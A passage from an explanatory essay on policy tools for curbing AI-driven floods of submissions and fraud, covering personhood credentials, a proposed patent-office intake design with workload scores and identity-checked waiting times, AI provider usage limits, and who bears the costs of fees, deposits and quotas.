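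Public bodies may also lack the legal power to set quotas. In 2007 the US patent office tried to limit applicants to 25 claims each as of right, with no more than five independent ones. Opponents challenged the rule in court, and the office withdrew it in 2009.

### Proving personhood without giving a name

Quotas fail if one person can open a hundred accounts, but checking everyone's passport would end anonymous speech online and create large collections of personal data. Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way to avoid both problems in *Personhood Credentials* (2024). A trusted organisation, such as a government, checks that someone is a real person and issues them a single digital credential. The holder can then prove to a website that they have one without revealing who they are.

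Each website sees a different pseudonym for the same person, and that pseudonym stays the same whenever the person returns. The website can therefore count the person's submissions and enforce a quota or a ban. The cryptography also prevents websites from comparing records to track a person across sites, even if the issuer helps them.

The credential shows only that an account belongs to a person, not that the person wrote the text or means well. Offenders could rent credentials from people who need money, much as gangs recruit money mules. If a credential rents for $20 a month and a website allows ten submissions per credential, each submission costs the offender an extra $2. That would make a scheme unprofitable if it earned cents per attempt, but not if it earned hundreds of dollars. One person could also get several credentials from different issuers. People who lack identity documents,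 or who fear the government that issues them, would need another way to qualify.

### Naito's intake design

*Flow-by-Flow* combines several of these instruments in a design for patent offices, journals and similar institutions. Under this design, nobody judges a submission's quality when it arrives. Naito reasons that an automatic judge would make mistakes that submitters could learn to exploit, and that a human judge would use up the time the design is meant to protect.

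A computer first estimates how much work each submission will take by counting its features. For a patent application these might be claims, pages and cited references. It divides each count by the median from a fixed earlier period, preferably before generative AI, and treats any result below 1 as 1. In its simplest form, the score is:

score = (claims ÷ median claims) × (pages ÷ median pages) × (references ÷ median references)

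An application with twice the median number of claims, twice the pages and half the references scores 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, because a short reference list does not offset extra claims and pages. Scoring several features makes it harder for applicants to cut one while keeping the substance, as European applicants did. The score is only a guess at the reviewer's work, and Naito says each institution would have to test it against its own records of review time.

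The second part is a cap on reviewers' total hours, such as 100 a week. They review each submission properly and carry unfinished ones over to the next week. This keeps them from rushing but does not prevent delay. If each week's submissions take 120 hours to review, the backlog grows by 20 hours a week.

The third part deals with the excess. A submission needs an extra step if its score exceeds a threshold or if the person has used up their allowance. In Naito's example, that person has to wait at an office where staff check their identity at the start and the end:

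waiting time = base time × (score ÷ threshold)

With a base time of two hours and a threshold of 2, the application that scored 4 requires a four-hour wait. One that scored eight times the threshold requires 16 hours, which the applicant can split into several visits. Someone over their allowance who submits an application below the threshold waits the base two hours. The filing date is set at submission, so waiting delays the decision but inventors keep their place ahead of rivals.

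Naito chose time instead of money because some applicants are thousands of times richer than others, but everyone has the same number of hours in a day. A rich applicant can hire people to wait, but 100,000 excess submissions still require 100,000 separate waits. Applicants will still pay for the wait if a submission is worth more to them than the wait costs. If waiting costs $30 an hour and an application scoring twice the threshold is worth $10,000 to its owner, the base time would have to exceed 166 hours to deter it.

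#### A gain of three years

Naito compared the full design with better supervision alone, such as hiring and training, in 100,000 simulated cases. In the median case, the full design kept up with the load for eight years instead of five.

The gain depends on how long the score keeps working. If applicants learned to get around it within about six years, the design outlasted supervision alone in fewer than half the cases. In a pessimistic case, where the score initially removed half the load and stopped working after five years, the median gain was zero. Naito notes that applicants might need only a year or two to learn to get around it, because language models are good at rewriting text to fit set limits. Nobody has tried the design, so how long the score would last is unknown.

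The simulation also makes quotas look more effective than they have been in practice. It assumes that total volume doubles under a per-person quota and then stops growing. The figures from arXiv and STOC give little reason to expect this where anyone may submit, because the number of submitters can keep rising. When Naito removed the limit on total volume and kept the score, the median gain fell to one year. A cap on review hours avoids this weakness because it holds however many people apply.

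Even when the design works, many submissions have to wait or go without review. In the median case, half of the demand was beyond capacity by the tenth year, compared with 82 per cent under supervision alone. By the twentieth year, the share was above 90 per cent under both approaches. Naito suggests quotas or lotteries if waiting times become unreasonable.

The wait is hardest on people with disabilities, people who live far from an office, and applicants in poor countries. Regional offices, registered proxies and hardship exemptions would reduce these burdens but not remove them. Checking identities creates sensitive records, and urgent cases need a separate route. Limits are also harder to justify in courts, because access to a court is a right. Naito therefore presents waiting only as proof that a design can meet all his requirements, and does not recommend it. He suggests that private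 platforms and journals start with quotas, the score and a cap on review time.

Naito defends the design by arguing that overload also harms people. Bad approvals can injure patients or other members of the public, and a hurried office may favour applicants with well-known names. By his own test, adoption makes sense only if the harm avoided during the extra years outweighs the waiting and the administration. He does not claim that any institution meets that test yet.

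### Limits set by AI providers

AI companies can limit volume before anyone produces a submission or an attack. They restrict how much each account can use in a given period, check the identity of some customers, and ban those who break the rules. Usage limits mainly ration scarce computing power, and customers with money can usually pay for more. How well bans work depends on how much it costs a banned customer to return.

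Suppose a fraudster pays $10 for a new account and sends 500 messages before the company closes it. The ban adds 2 cents to the cost of each message. If identity checks raise the price of a usable account to $200, and better monitoring lets the company close it after 50 messages, the ban adds $4 per message. That is more than twice what Heiding and colleagues' average scam email would earn. Account checks and monitoring therefore reinforce each other.

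Neither measure works against an offender who has downloaded an open-weight model, because there is no account to close. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) calls even the guardrails on company-run services only "modestly effective".

Open models are now only months behind closed ones. The machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated a longer gap for hacking.

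A provider's limits delay an activity by a few months if it needs the newest capabilities, but hardly at all if older models can already do it. The scam emails in Heiding and colleagues' experiment came from 2024 models, so stricter rules on the latest systems would not make such emails harder to produce.

Provider limits still deter some people after an open model catches up with the provider's model. The most capable open models take some skill to set up and need specialised hardware, which offenders have to buy or rent. Companies that rent out the hardware can check their customers, but an offender needs to find only one that doesn't, and smaller models run on an ordinary laptop.

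### Who bears the burden

The main objection to all these limits is that they do not separate harmful attempts from honest ones. A fee deters anyone who expects to gain less than the fee, whether or not they are honest. If a poor household expects $40 from a benefit claim and a fraudster expects $500, a $50 fee stops the household but still leaves the fraudster an expected gain of $450. Any fee high enough to stop the fraudster would also stop the household.

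A refundable deposit falls mainly on fraudsters. Suppose applicants pay $100 and lose it only if reviewers find fraud. If reviewers wrongly accuse 2 per cent of honest applicants and catch 80 per cent of fraudsters, the deposit costs an honest applicant $2 on average and a fraudster $80. But a poor household still has to find $100 at the start, and reviewers have to check each claim before returning the money.

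Quotas treat rich and poor alike, but they restrict honest people who produce a lot. The scientist Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv now limits the scientific record to what its volunteers have time to handle. Researchers with AI and automated laboratories can get from a question to a result in days, and even a paper that moderators reject counts towards the monthly limit. This objection is strong if much of the new volume is good work. But Dietterich points out that a flood of poor papers delays good ones, so having no quota also restricts honest researchers.

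The choice of limit should therefore depend on who is causing the growth. The NIH's cap on grant applications suited a problem caused by a few heavy users. A similar cap would do little about AI-drafted lawsuits, which come largely from people who sue once. An endorsement rule or a high entry fee would reduce those lawsuits, but by turning away first-time plaintiffs, some of whom have good claims.

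An institution can protect occasional users by giving everyone a free allowance and charging only for use beyond it. The European Patent Office, for example, charges for claims in a patent application only after the first 15. But heavy users can avoid paying by dividing their work among many accounts unless the institution checks identities.

### Strengthening the target instead

Cutting the number of attempts by 90 per cent prevents as many successful attacks as cutting each attempt's chance of success by 90 per cent, but a limit on attempts also restricts honest users. When a software company repairs a flaw instead, its own engineers bear the burden and honest users face no new restrictions.

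Strengthening the target is usually better than limiting volume when one repair defeats every attempt of the same kind, as with a known software flaw, or when no gatekeeper sees the attempts. A hospital cannot impose a quota on foreign criminals who run their own models, but it can install updates and keep backups that would let it recover without paying a ransom. Rescorla likewise recommends focusing on the effects of misuse, because preventing sophisticated people from misusing models is impractical.

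Limiting attempts is better when each attempt does harm by using up somebody's time. A court cannot make itself immune to 10,000 weak lawsuits, because a judge has to review each one before dismissing it. Limits also suit activities where one institution receives every attempt and can identify who made it.

A limit should also apply to the offender's scarcest input. The hypothetical fraud ring had only enough people to move the money from 500 frauds a month, so it would still commit 500 if a quota cut its messages by 90 per cent. If banks held large payments to new recipients for a day, and this halved the number of transfers the ring could complete before victims complained, the ring would commit 250 a month. The delay would inconvenience some honest customers, but far fewer people than a limit on everyone's messages would. Banks would also have to delay payments for cryptocurrency, or the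 ring could switch to those.
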